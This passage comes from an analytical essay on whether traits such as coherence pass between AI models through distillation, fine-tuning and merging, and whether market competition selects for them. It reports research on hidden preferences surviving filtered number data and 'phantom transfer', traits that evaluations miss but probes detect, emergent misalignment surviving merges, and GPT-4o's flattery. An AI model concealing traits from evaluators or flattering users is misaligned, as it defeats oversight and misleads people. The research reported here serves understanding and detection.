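Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives a chain of such steps. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named the owl. This teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of random lists of numbers, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on what remained to make generation one. They continued to generation ten, each time training a fresh copy on the previous generation's numbers,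 so only the first teacher trained on text about owls.

They ran three such lineages. At each generation, they asked the model 20 new questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. The teachers mentioned an owl every time. Across the three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in generation one (100 of 180 answers) and 21.1% in generation ten (38 of 180). The original Qwen model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

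Most of the loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the average retention per step, r, satisfies

55.6 × r⁹ = 21.1

which gives r = 0.90. The preference became more stable as it went along, with average retention rising from 0.86 per step between generations one and five to 0.93 between generations five and ten.

The researchers also built an internal probe by finding the direction in which fine-tuning on owls had moved the teachers' activations away from the original model's. They then measured how far each later model had moved in that direction. To keep the test independent, they scored each lineage with a direction taken from the other two lineages' teachers. At one layer, the probe's reading fell to about 75% of the teacher's value in generation one and 57.5% in generation ten, an average retention of 97% per generation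 after the first. The decline slowed but had not stopped, so ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

The probe also detected the preference in models whose answers did not show it. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, the generation-ten students mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on all 20 questions. The researchers then subtracted the original model's activations from each generation-ten student's and added the difference to the original model. With no system prompt, this steered model named owls 18.9% of the time. Differences from two lineages that had not inherited the trait never had this effect.

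The preference probably came to depend on the default prompt because every student was trained under it. Anyone testing the students' behavior under a different prompt would wrongly conclude that the lineage had lost the trait. It is unknown whether a student that shows no preference can still pass it on.

Retention gives an estimate of heritability when a lineage that prefers owls is compared with one that has no such preference. If the lineage without the preference stays at zero, a gap of 100 percentage points between the parents shrinks to 55.6 between their successors, a slope of 0.56. The slope averages about 0.90 over the later steps.

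These figures are probably higher than a typical lineage would produce. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because many of their answers passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight named owls every time. Teachers that behave identically on a test can therefore differ greatly in how much they pass on. Every generation also restarted from the same base model, whereas developers often change the base model between generations.

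Preferences can fade even when the training text expresses them openly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned models on documents written by their predecessors. Traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Two increases appeared with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

### Does coherence pass on?

A love of owls is value content, not coherence, and none of these experiments tested whether the students' choices were consistent with one another.

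If Blank and colleagues are right about the mechanism, coherence may be harder to transmit through unrelated data than a single preference is. Pushing activations in one direction can make a model favor owls, but it is less clear that any one direction would make thousands of separate choices agree. An instruction to choose consistently might still produce such a direction, and researchers could test whether adding it to an untrained model raises the model's coherence score.

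An inherited preference can make a model less coherent. The generation-ten students sometimes chose owls under one system prompt but never without it, so their choices depended on an irrelevant sentence, much as in the framing effect.

Ordinary distillation seems more likely to pass on coherence, because the training answers themselves can be consistent or inconsistent. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation makes small models more coherent than their teachers, mainly because GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 Standard on the value ladders. More of Mini's curves also showed a reliable upward trend, so it did not score higher by ignoring the differences between rungs. However, the even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano had no such advantage, and all three models are finished products that may differ in much more than distillation.

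The conjecture might be true for two reasons. A small student cannot store every exception in its teacher's behavior, so it may learn a simpler pattern, such as a single ranking. Developers may also clean the data, for example by keeping the majority answer from five attempts. If a teacher chooses a kayak over a mug 70% of the time, the cleaned data favor the kayak 84% of the time. But this cleaning only removes random variation. If the teacher also prefers the mug to a pencil and the pencil to the kayak, each 70% of the time, cleaning strengthens all three preferences and makes the student's preferences more reliably circular.

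To test the conjecture, researchers could train identical small models on answers from a large teacher, on answers from a teacher of their own size, and on text that no model wrote. Comparing the trained models would separate the effect of distillation from that of size. The experiment would need several seeds and a control for fine-tuning itself, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even training on data from a teacher with no particular preference can shift a student's preferences.

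Finding that distillation raises average coherence, as the conjecture predicts, would not show that coherence is heritable. Suppose two teachers pass 40% and 60% of the value-ladder curves, and their students pass 60% and 65%. The average rises from 50% to 62.5%, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, so the slope of student scores on teacher scores is only 0.25. Distillation would then improve both lineages while erasing most of the difference between them that selection could act on.

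To estimate the slope of student coherence against teacher coherence, researchers would need many teachers that differed in coherence. They could create these by adding contradictory answers to some teachers' training data. They should also train equally coherent teachers to rank outcomes in opposite orders. If the students were equally coherent but disagreed about which outcomes were best, coherence would have passed to them independently of any particular values. Testing the students on outcomes absent from the distillation data would show whether they had learned to be consistent or only memorized a consistent set of answers.

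### When companies distill their rivals

Companies also distill their competitors' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

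In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens development time. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used it to train its V3 and R1 models, and Alibaba used it to improve Qwen. The accusers are a competitor and a rival government, but they name specific companies, models and methods.

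A company that distills a rival's model presumably wants the model's skill at reasoning or coding, but may get other traits as well. Feng and colleagues describe experiments on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. The preference can pass to a different family of models even after filters remove every answer that mentions the country. Later investigations traced this to subtle hints in the wording. Such answers resemble what companies collect from each other much more than lists of numbers do.

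Distillation between companies makes it hard to say which models belong to which lineage. If the agencies are right, some Qwen models descend partly from Alibaba's earlier models and partly from American ones. A researcher who treated Qwen and Claude as independent lineages would overestimate how much evidence their scores provide. Distillation also separates a model's fitness from its sales, because the models that rivals distill from it are its successors but earn its owner nothing.

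If coherence does pass through distillation, it would also vary less between models, leaving competition less to select on. In the earlier two-lineage example, A's model scored 0.6 for coherence and B's scored 0.4. If B's next model got 30% of its coherence from A's outputs and the rest from its own recipe, it would score 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. With A unchanged, the gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.14 and the variance from 0.0100 to 0.0049. Because the selection term is proportional to this variance, competition in the next generation would raise average coherence by only about 0.020 instead of 0.040, even if customers cared about coherence just as much.

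AI companies are trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by around 90% to 99%. If these defenses keep working, rival model lineages may become more distinct again.

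## What carries over through fine-tuning and merging

When a developer fine-tunes or merges existing models, the new model receives their weights directly, so its parent models are usually clear. Companies do this privately when they update a product, but researchers can study it best in open models, whose weights anyone can download and change.

### Family trees of open models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the website that hosts most open models. A developer who uploads a modified model can tag it with the name of the model it came from, and the researchers used these tags to link children to parents. The tags cover fine-tunes, merges, adapters (small sets of extra weights) and quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. One tree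 starts with IBM's granite-3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues studied traits recorded in each model's metadata, which lists things like license, languages and task, and in its model card, the documentation its developers write. They did not study the models' behavior. They compared metadata and model cards separately, measuring how closely the terms in two records matched and giving more weight to rare terms. They used only fine-tunes for this comparison, so that every model had a single parent.

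Models from the same family tree were much more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were more like each other than either was like the parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would pick up different errors. The observed pattern arises if siblings make the same changes. Laufer and colleagues conclude that traits change fast and in consistent directions. The license changed between parent and child in 15% of cases, usually from a restrictive one to a more permissive one, and the task changed in 23%. Children also supported fewer languages, drifting toward English, and their model cards were about half as long.

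Some of this resemblance probably comes from fine-tuning tools, which insert phrases such as "automatically generated" into model cards. About 30% of the cards for derived models contain such a phrase. The cards of two models made with the same tool may share wording that their parent's card lacks, even if the models behave very differently.

Heritability can also be high when siblings closely resemble each other. Suppose two parent models score 40 and 60 for coherence, and fine-tuning adds 15 points to every child. Siblings then have identical scores, 15 points above their parent's, but the slope of child scores on parent scores is 1 because the families remain 20 points apart. In the Price equation, the 15 points count as transmission change.

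Hugging Face could supply far more parent-child pairs for a study of coherence than the leading companies' flagship models. A researcher could run the value ladders on its base models and their fine-tunes. The number of different parents would still limit the precision of the slope, since a thousand fine-tunes of one base model show almost nothing about whether a more coherent base model would have had more coherent fine-tunes.

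### Behavioral traces of descent

Evidence about inherited behavior comes mainly from provenance tests, which developers use to check whether someone has copied their model. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, based one on how models refuse harmful requests. They gave a model harmful and harmless requests, averaged its internal activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction inside the model called a refusal vector. They then compared the vectors of 76 derived models with those of six base models and matched each to the most similar base. All 76 matches were correct. The average margin over the wrong candidates was largest for quantized copies, at 0.95, and smallest for merges, at 0.80. Even models whose safety training someone had deliberately broken kept a similarity of about 0.5 to their base, compared with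 nearly zero for unrelated models.

This method compares the models' internal activations rather than their answers. Networks trained from different random weights usually represent the same idea along different directions in their activations, so two unrelated models could refuse the same requests and still have a similarity near zero. The fingerprint is therefore better evidence of inherited weights than of inherited behavior.

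*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether models are related using only their answers to multiple-choice questions. The method picks 40 questions from a set of 3,000. The original model gets each of these wrong by a wide margin and gives the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, while an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the base model's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10. With 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs, which included fine-tunes and merges, and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

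A model's firm mistakes can therefore survive changes to its weights. Stemma does not show whether the model's overall consistency also survives, because the method picks questions that the parent answers consistently.

Child models also differ from their parents. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a piece of text. The classifiers could distinguish fine-tuned versions of the same base model. They also distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

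The experiment in which Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between two base models bears more directly on coherence. One of the biases they measured was the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome, which violates the independence requirement of expected utility theory. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.00 and T5 scored 0.09. After fine-tuning on their original data, they scored −0.13 and 0.17, so OLMo now showed the reverse of the effect. After fine-tuning on the swapped data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

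The base model therefore seems to influence how models fine-tuned from it depart from coherence, even when it shows no such bias itself, so its score on a coherence test may miss some of what it passes on. Itzhak and colleagues also found that the base model mattered more than the instruction data in other people's fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Mistral. But each comparison had only two base models, which is too few to estimate heritability.

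### How merging works

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest method is a weighted average:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of models A and B, and λ is B's share. If a weight is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, an equal merge sets it to 0.4.

Some developers average saved versions of a model as part of ordinary training. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base model is an average of the last six versions saved during pretraining, with more weight on the later ones. These versions were close together, so the merge mainly smoothed out noise from the end of training.

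Averaging can also combine models with different training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned copies of a LLaMA model on different rewards, such as the completeness and the factual accuracy of a summary, and then averaged their weights. The merged models came close to models trained on a weighted sum of the rewards, which take much more compute to produce. This works because the copies start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them. It fails for models trained separately from scratch because their weights do not line up, so the hundredth unit in one network may do a different job from the hundredth unit in another.

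A merge recipe can be much more complicated than a single average. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recipe as a choice of models, a set of mixing proportions for each layer, and decisions about whether to reorder or repeat layers. A recipe for two large models can contain hundreds of numbers.

Developers can search for good merging recipes with a process modeled on evolution. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) uses an algorithm called CMA-ES, which tests the models produced by a batch of recipes and draws the next batch from around the most successful recipes. The tests measured skills such as solving math problems. *EvoGM* (2026) reports a search that merged ten specialized models built on Qwen3-8B.

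*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) makes merging more like breeding. Its program repeatedly merges pairs from an archive of models, favoring a second parent that does well where the first does badly. It picks a random point in the weights and mixes the parents in different proportions on each side of it. The child enters the archive if it scores higher than the worst model there. A search like this favors coherence only to the extent that coherence improves the test scores.

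### Which traits survive a merge

Merging can strengthen or weaken some behavioral traits by degrees. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned models to have high or low levels of five personality traits, such as agreeableness. They subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights and added the difference to other models in varying amounts. When they added a single trait, the amount added correlated with the resulting personality score at above 0.9. When they added all five at once, the average correlation fell to about 0.6, so the traits interfered with one another.

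Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied emergent misalignment, a trait that developers had not trained directly. Models with this trait were fine-tuned only to give bad medical or financial advice, but they also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned model with either a harmless model or a misaligned model fine-tuned on the other kind of advice. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained.

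| Partner's share of the merge | Misaligned partner (Qwen, Llama) | Harmless partner (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89%, 92% | 78%, 77% |
| 25% | 84%, 86% | 51%, 30% |
| 40% | 96%, 83% | 10%, 5% |
| 50% | 95%, 92% | 1%, 0% |

An equal merge with a harmless model kept almost none of the broad misalignment, rather than the half expected from simple averaging. The bad advice that the developers had directly trained the model to give on the original subject faded more slowly. When the harmless partner made up 40% of a Qwen merge, the merged model kept 37% of the bad medical advice but 10% of the broad misalignment. The experiments merged only adapters, so full sets of weights might behave differently.

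Merging can weaken useful traits too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging instruction-tuned models back toward their base models lowered their scores on avoiding toxic text to about the base models' level but hardly changed their knowledge of hazardous subjects.

Coherence may be like emergent misalignment in that developers rarely train for it directly. If so, it should survive best when both parent models have it. But the two misaligned models shared a specific behavior, while two equally coherent models may have opposite goals.

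Another of Zhou and Rodolà's experiments suggests that merging may not fully reproduce what a model learns from training on two tasks together. They studied models that answer questions about another model's activations. One model, trained on both tasks together, extracted a secret word 23.7% of the time. Models trained on either task alone managed no more than 9.5%, and no merge of those two exceeded 12.6%. Merging might also fail to produce consistency across subjects. One model may make consistent choices about medicine and another about money, but neither has learned how to trade health against money, and merging them may not teach them to.

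### How coherent parents can have an incoherent child

Whether a combination of coherent models is coherent depends on what is combined. Suppose three specialist models each rank three plans coherently. The cost specialist ranks them A, B, C; the speed specialist ranks them B, C, A; and the safety specialist ranks them C, A, B.

One way to combine the specialists is to take a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose each specialist gives 2 points to its top-ranked plan, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and the weights are 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for safety.

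- Plan A: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2
- Plan B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1
- Plan C: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7

The combined ranking is A, B, C. Other weights might give another order or a tie, but never a cycle, because each plan gets a single number. The same holds for gambles, since the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. A weighted sum of coherent utility functions is therefore coherent.

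Majority choice instead gives the group cyclic preferences. The cost and safety specialists choose A over B, the cost and speed specialists choose B over C, and the speed and safety specialists choose C over A. A trader could therefore run a money pump on the group, although no single member is vulnerable.

Ramon Llull described this problem in church elections in the thirteenth century, and Condorcet later formalized it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies the idea to single language models, which learn from millions of authors with incompatible values. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. On these dilemmas, the effective number of separate rankings in a model ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

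Averaging weights doesn't guarantee either the coherent result or the cyclic one. Rame and colleagues point out that when models are close together, averaging their weights is roughly like averaging their outputs. For a choice between two plans, the relevant output is the model's score for one minus its score for the other. Suppose this difference equals the gap in utility. The cost and safety specialists then each favor A over B by 1, and the speed specialist favors B over A by 2. The average is zero for this pair and for the other two, so the merged model is indifferent between all three plans, which is coherent.

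Now suppose each specialist is equally confident about every choice, favoring the plan it prefers by 2 however small the gap in utility. The average for A over B is (2 + 2 − 2) / 3, or about 0.67, so the merged model chooses A about 66% of the time. It also chooses B over C and C over A 66% of the time, so its preferences form a cycle even though the specialists' rankings are the same as before. When the models are further apart, the averaging approximation itself fails, and the parents' outputs are a poor guide to what the merged model will do.

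Merging could also make a child more coherent than its parents. If three models share a ranking but each makes independent random errors, averaging their outputs cuts the variance of the errors to a third. As with distillation, higher average coherence among the children would not by itself show that coherence is heritable.

### Blending inheritance

Suppose that coherence does simply average, so that each merged model scores halfway between its two parents. If the parents are unrelated and coherence scores have a variance of V, the variance among the children is

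V/4 + V/4 = V/2

Every round of merging halves the variance in coherence scores. If the scores start with a standard deviation of 8 points, their variance is 64. After four rounds, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2 points. The same preference for coherent models would then raise average coherence by only a sixteenth as much per generation as it did at the start.

This is an old objection to Darwin's theory. Many nineteenth-century biologists thought offspring blended their parents' traits, and in 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that blending would swamp a rare advantage before selection could spread it. Mendelian genetics removed the problem because genes pass on whole, so variation hidden in one generation can reappear in the next. In the merging example, selection weakens because the models become too similar, even though heritability stays perfect, meaning that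 a line relating children's scores to their parents' average has a slope of 1.

Merging removes less variance when the parents are already alike. If the parents' scores have variance V and correlation r, the children's variance is V(1 + r)/2, so at a correlation of 0.9 each round removes only 5%. New fine-tuning can also replace the variance that merging removes. If fine-tuning adds 16 in every generation and the parents are uncorrelated, the variance settles at 32, where merging removes as much as fine-tuning adds.

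Abrantes and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they evolved small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In a standard genetic algorithm, combining pairs of parents helped at first, but the population soon became too uniform and ended with a worse solution than it reached without combining them. Their method preserves variety by limiting the total credit available to the models for each training example. A model that correctly handles examples most others get wrong can therefore survive even with an unremarkable overall score.

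Real traits may not blend so evenly. In experiments by Zhou and Rodolà, broad misalignment behaved more like a recessive gene, which has a visible effect only if both parents pass it on. An equal merge of a misaligned model and a harmless one showed almost no misalignment. Merging that child equally with its misaligned parent would partly restore the trait, because the result would be three-quarters misaligned parent and one-quarter harmless parent. Merges in those proportions kept 51% of the misalignment in Qwen and 30% in Llama.

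Merging probably has little effect at present. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other ways of deriving a model, and simple averaging works only between models with a common base. Averaging could make the descendants of one open model more alike, but it cannot erase differences between models that companies pretrain separately.

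## What market success rewards and how noisy it is

Even if coherence passes reliably from one model to the next, competition raises it only if the more coherent models leave more successors. Biologists can measure an animal's fitness by counting its offspring. A model leaves successors only if its developer or someone else reuses part of it or its recipe. A model that sells well may still have a fitness close to zero if its developer then starts again with a different recipe.

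### From a user's choice to the next recipe

In the Marginal Revolution post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, the economist Tyler Cowen describes how customers' choices usually influence which AI models get made. A customer who prefers OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's gives OpenAI revenue, and OpenAI makes more of what sells. The customer may also influence other people, and will probably buy the next model if they liked this one. Cowen thinks this process rewards usefulness but also sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

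In an earlier post, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen complained that Hendrycks had no formal model of the people who choose between AIs. A very simple one treats the route as a chain. More coherent models have to satisfy customers better, satisfied customers have to bring in more revenue, and revenue has to lead to more successors. If each step depends only on the one before it, and the relationships are roughly linear, then

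r(coherence, fitness) = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the correlations for the three steps. Suppose they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The product is 0.09. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so coherence would account for less than 1% of the differences in fitness. Nobody knows the real correlations, but the product can never exceed the smallest of them, and one weak step is enough to make selection weak.

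Coherence also has to compete with cost. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that a developer who wants to sell t tokens can charge a price of

p = ωf(q) − δt

where q is the model's quality, f describes how demand responds to quality, and ω and δ are constants. Coherence would matter here only as a part of q. If each token costs c to produce, the developer earns the most by selling (ωf(q) − c)/2δ tokens, for a profit of (ωf(q) − c)²/4δ before training costs. Value to the buyer and cost to the developer enter this formula only through the gap between them. Making a model worth 50 cents more per million tokens therefore has exactly the same effect on profit as making it 50 cents cheaper to run. A developer with an erratic model can make up the difference with more efficient servers.

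Some models never reach customers at all, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 after safety tests.

### Successors that earn their parents nothing

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can spread without bringing their developers any revenue. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything.

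Some adopters use these models to build new ones. Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1 from a system it had adapted from Qwen, and plans to use it for document review that previously ran on Claude. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) also reports that the legal technology company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports over 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

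A lineage's fitness therefore depends on whether one counts spending, tokens or derivatives. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analyzed 380 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models through one connection. In the last week of their data, in April 2026, open-weight models processed 48% of the tokens but earned 15% of the money. If closed models scored 0.6 for coherence and open ones 0.4, the average would be 0.57 weighted by spending and 0.50 weighted by tokens. Weighted by the number of public derivatives, it would be close to 0.4, because outsiders cannot download a closed model and modify it.

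Spending is probably the best of these measures for a developer that pays for its next model out of sales, but a poor one for a developer with other sources of money. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. A lineage with that kind of support can continue even if it loses customers.

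The two committees conclude that cost, customization and near-frontier performance are driving adoption. They do not list consistency, though some buyers may count it as performance. Demand for customization could work against inheritance, because the more a company changes a model, the less the parent's coherence predicts the child's. The committees warn that derivative models carry the original's training and behavior. The provenance tests on fine-tuned models support this for refusals and characteristic mistakes, but no one has run such a test for coherence.

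### What else moves sales

Demand for models also depends on many things that have little to do with how consistently they choose. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied business use on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30%. Many buyers were apparently paying about ten times as much for something the benchmarks did not capture. Consistency might partly explain their choice, but so might speed, security, technical support or habit.

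Economists disagree about how much price matters. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model and estimate that a 1% price cut raises a host's traffic by slightly more than 1% in the short run. Borri and colleagues used records of what customers actually paid and, with stricter controls, found no reliable effect. Over longer periods, prices change so much that they could outweigh small differences in quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years.

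Capability matters more for some jobs than for others. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, programmers used models close to the frontier, while much weaker models dominated role-play and translation. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

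Customers can end up choosing a model because of where it is sold, without comparing it with others. During the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, Azure sold OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, while Amazon's and Google's clouds sold Anthropic's. A company whose data was already on Azure had a reason to choose GPT whatever it thought of Claude. A shortage of computing power can also limit how many people use a model, even when more want it. In August 2025, OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers because it needed so many chips, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Reputation and timing probably matter too. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, identifies "foundational cohorts" of users who stay with a model much longer than others.

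Most of these causes add variation in fitness that coherence does not explain. Capability may be an exception, because more capable models were also more coherent on fitted rankings of outcomes. Customers who pay for capability might therefore select for coherence without noticing it, which biologists call indirect selection. But coherence on the value ladders showed no such trend with model size, so the effect may be limited to kinds of coherence on which leading models already score close to the maximum.

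### Fast turnover of models, slower turnover of developers

The market for models looks very competitive. Between January and December 2025, the number of models available on OpenRouter rose from about 250 to about 650. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually held the top position for only a few months. The ten most-used models at the end of their study had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier.

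Much of this turnover comes from developers replacing their own products. For example, Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took traffic from older Sonnet models. Such replacement doesn't move market share between lineages, so it contributes nothing to selection between recipes. Borri and colleagues report what share of each top ten remained 12 weeks later, averaged over the last 90 days of their data.

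| Ranking by | Top ten models still in the top ten | Top ten developers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80% | 90% |
| Tokens | 35% | 85% |
| Spending | 35% | 80% |

Spending on OpenRouter has also become more concentrated among developers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for developers' shares of spending rose from 1,996 in January 2024 to 3,436 in April 2026, which is equivalent to going from five developers of equal size to about three. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a fall from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, so the trend depends on which part of the market one measures. By either measurement, only a few recipes have a large share.

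Individual customers try many models but usually settle on one. The average OpenRouter account used more than five models over the period that Borri and colleagues studied, and 70% of accounts used at least two providers. In the latest month, only 36% of applications used two or more models. Demirer and colleagues found that even firms using several models mostly gave more than 90% of their work to one of them.

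This pattern lets customers compare how consistent models are, but only briefly. For the five leading developers in the study by Borri and colleagues, only 6% to 13% of new accounts were still active in the twelfth week. Most people who leave after a few days will not see a flaw that appears once in a thousand tasks. Those who stay long enough to find it may have built the model into their products by then. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded Chinese model would take six months.

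OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its customers are mostly developers who can switch models by changing a line of code. People who use a chatbot through an app, or whose employer chose it, probably switch less often.

### How reliable public leaderboards are

Customers who cannot test many models themselves may rely on public rankings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies tested many private versions of their models on the site and could choose to publish only the best results. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

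Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true level. A rival that submitted only one version would not benefit from this selection effect.

Companies also had unequal access to the site's data. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it. In one of the study's experiments, even limited extra data from the site improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. A high rank can therefore reflect training on the kind of question the site's users ask. Voters also judge one exchange at a time, so a model that gives two people opposite advice can win both votes.

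### Consistency and adoption

No one appears to have published a measurement of whether more consistent models win more customers. Researchers have usage data and coherence scores but have not combined them. The obvious first step would be to regress each model's market share on its value-ladder score, price, benchmark results and age.

An estimate of how coherence affects market success would be hard to interpret. Demirer and colleagues get their most credible estimate of the effect of price by comparing hosts that charge different amounts for the same model on the same day. That method cannot work for coherence, because a model is about equally coherent wherever it runs. A researcher would have to compare different models, which also differ in capability, brand and distribution. A developer could do better by randomly giving some customers a more consistent version of the same model and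 comparing subscription renewal rates. Companies may well run such tests privately.

### Users' revolt over GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the clearest public case of customers reacting to a model's character. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI released it in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users grew attached to its warm manner, but it could go too far. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model overly flattering.

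On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a newly trained model. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and complaints filled a Reddit discussion where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions about the launch. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, as subscribers were canceling.

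OpenAI also started reworking the tone of GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, as Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025) reported. Altman wanted a personality warmer than GPT-5's but less divisive than GPT-4o's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company rewrote the standing instructions that set GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. This change did not require retraining.

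OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred its conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, believing that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had dealt with most of the complaints. According to TechRadar's *'Time to cancel' OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again*, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how many people liked the model, since it was no longer the default and free users had lost access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users protested again, partly because they still found the newer model cold.

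Customers therefore affected later models, but mostly by prompting OpenAI to redesign them. Keeping GPT-4o on sale for six more months preserved the old model but gave it no successors. The changes to GPT-5 and the models after it count as transmission change in the Price equation, even though lost subscriptions helped to prompt them. GPT-5.1 used much less bold and italics than either GPT-5 or GPT-4o on the style scores from Findeis and colleagues, so OpenAI did not simply restore the old style.

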